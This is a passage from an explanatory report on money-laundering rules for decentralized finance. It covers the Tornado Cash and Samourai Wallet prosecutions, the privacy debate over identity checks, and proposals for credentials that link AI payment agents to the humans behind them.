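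Identity-check rules have had almost no effect on DeFi. FATF's standards apply only to DeFi services that somebody controls, and 132 of 142 countries had not identified one in their territory. Only two had licensed or registered any.

### Whether writing the code is a crime

If no company runs a service, governments may go after the people who built it. The longest fight has been over Tornado Cash. When the US Treasury sanctioned its mixing contracts, it said people had used them to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. After an appeals court ruled against it, the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a judge in Texas barred it from enforcing them again.

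The cases against the developers continued because they concern the developers' conduct, not the status of the code. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him with an electronic tag in February 2025.

Roman Storm went on trial in New York in July 2025. His lawyers argued that he had never held users' money and could not have stopped the contracts. Prosecutors said that he and his partners ran the website most people used, made money from the service and kept going when they knew hackers were using it. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that a business can transmit money without controlling it, which removed Storm's best legal argument. In August the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum sentence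 of five years. The jury couldn't agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, while he was still awaiting sentencing, prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

The government's position has since shifted. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralized and never takes custody of users' money. A later administration can drop this policy. It also came too late for the two developers of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service, who had already pleaded guilty to the same conspiracy charge and were sentenced to five and four years in November 2025. A bill introduced in the House in August 2025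 would limit the crime to businesses that control customers' money.

Merely publishing wallet software for AI agents is probably lawful in the United States. FinCEN said in its 2019 guidance that supplying software is different from transmitting money. The developer's legal risk grows when they also run a website, collect fees and learn that some users are criminals.

### The argument over identifying everyone

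Regulators argue that a rule with gaps mostly burdens honest customers, because criminals move to whichever country or service doesn't apply it. FATF gives the example of the Cambodian group Huione. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. Regulators also cite the scale of harm. The June 2025 statement in Comsure put cryptocurrency activity linked to fraud and scams at about $51 billion in 2024.

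Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency users, and civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the system collects records on everybody to find a few. Police normally need a warrant to search someone's papers, but US courts have held since the 1970s that this protection doesn't cover records a customer has handed to a bank. James Harper, one of more than 14,000 Coinbase customers whose records the tax authority obtained, challenged this. An appeals court ruled against him in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

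The objection is stronger for a blockchain than for a bank. A leaked bank statement covers a limited period, but anyone who can link a name to an address can read that address's whole transaction history.

The identity data that exchanges collect can also leak. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers abroad to copy the records of about 69,000 customers, including home addresses and, for some, images of identity documents. Kidnappers as well as scammers can use a list of people who own cryptocurrency and where they live.

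The two sides disagree most about how much crime the checks prevent, and the evidence on that is poor. A 2018 survey of 19 large US banks found that police followed up on about 4% of the suspicious activity reports the banks filed. The survey came from the banks' lobby group, and a report can help an investigation years later without anyone calling the bank. But the Bybit figures don't suggest that checks stop a well-organized thief. The checks seem more useful for finding people afterward, as with Sterlingov, and for making ordinary offenders afraid of being found.

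Critics add that software developers have free-speech rights, citing a 1999 appeals court opinion that treated encryption code as speech. That argument supports Storm's right to publish the Tornado Cash code, but it is a weaker defense of his role in running the website, which is closer to operating a business.

### Proposals to identify the person behind an agent

Several groups want agents to carry proof of who is behind them, which a seller could check the way an exchange checks a passport. Their proposals differ in what the proof would show.

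| Proposal | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation credentials, from South and other researchers (2025) | That an identified user gave this agent certain powers | Whether the agent stays within the user's real wishes |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025) | That a merchant is dealing with an agent Visa has approved | Agents that pay without cards |
| AgentKit, from the identity company World (March 2026) | That a unique human backs the agent | Who the human is |
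| Identity checks inside DeFi contracts, on which the US Treasury sought comments in August 2025 | That a user holds an accepted credential | Contracts that don't ask for one |

The first design builds on the system that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. The user signs a statement that names the agent, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date. A seller checks the signature before accepting an order. If the agent misbehaves, the seller knows whom to blame, and the user can cancel the statement.

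World scans people's irises to establish that each is a different human. A website could use this to give each person one free trial, however many agents they run, but an exchange couldn't use it to meet the identification rules, which require a name.

Credentials could spread quickly in x402 if a few companies wanted them. If the largest facilitator on Base required one, most buyers there would have to get it or find sellers that use another facilitator. ERC-8004, the voluntary registry for agents, has no such effect because nobody verifies who owns the registered agents.

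A credential also shows only that a person once vouched for an agent. That person may since have lost interest, lost control of the machine or sold the credential, and the listings on RentAHuman suggest that there would be buyers. Short expiry dates and repeated checks would help, but the person would have to be involved more often.

None of these proposals would affect a plain transfer between two self-custody wallets, since the network checks only the signature and the balance. The program in the example would still need a sponsor before it could pay its supplier. A delegation credential might reduce the sponsor's paperwork when connecting the program to an exchange, but the account would still be in the sponsor's name.
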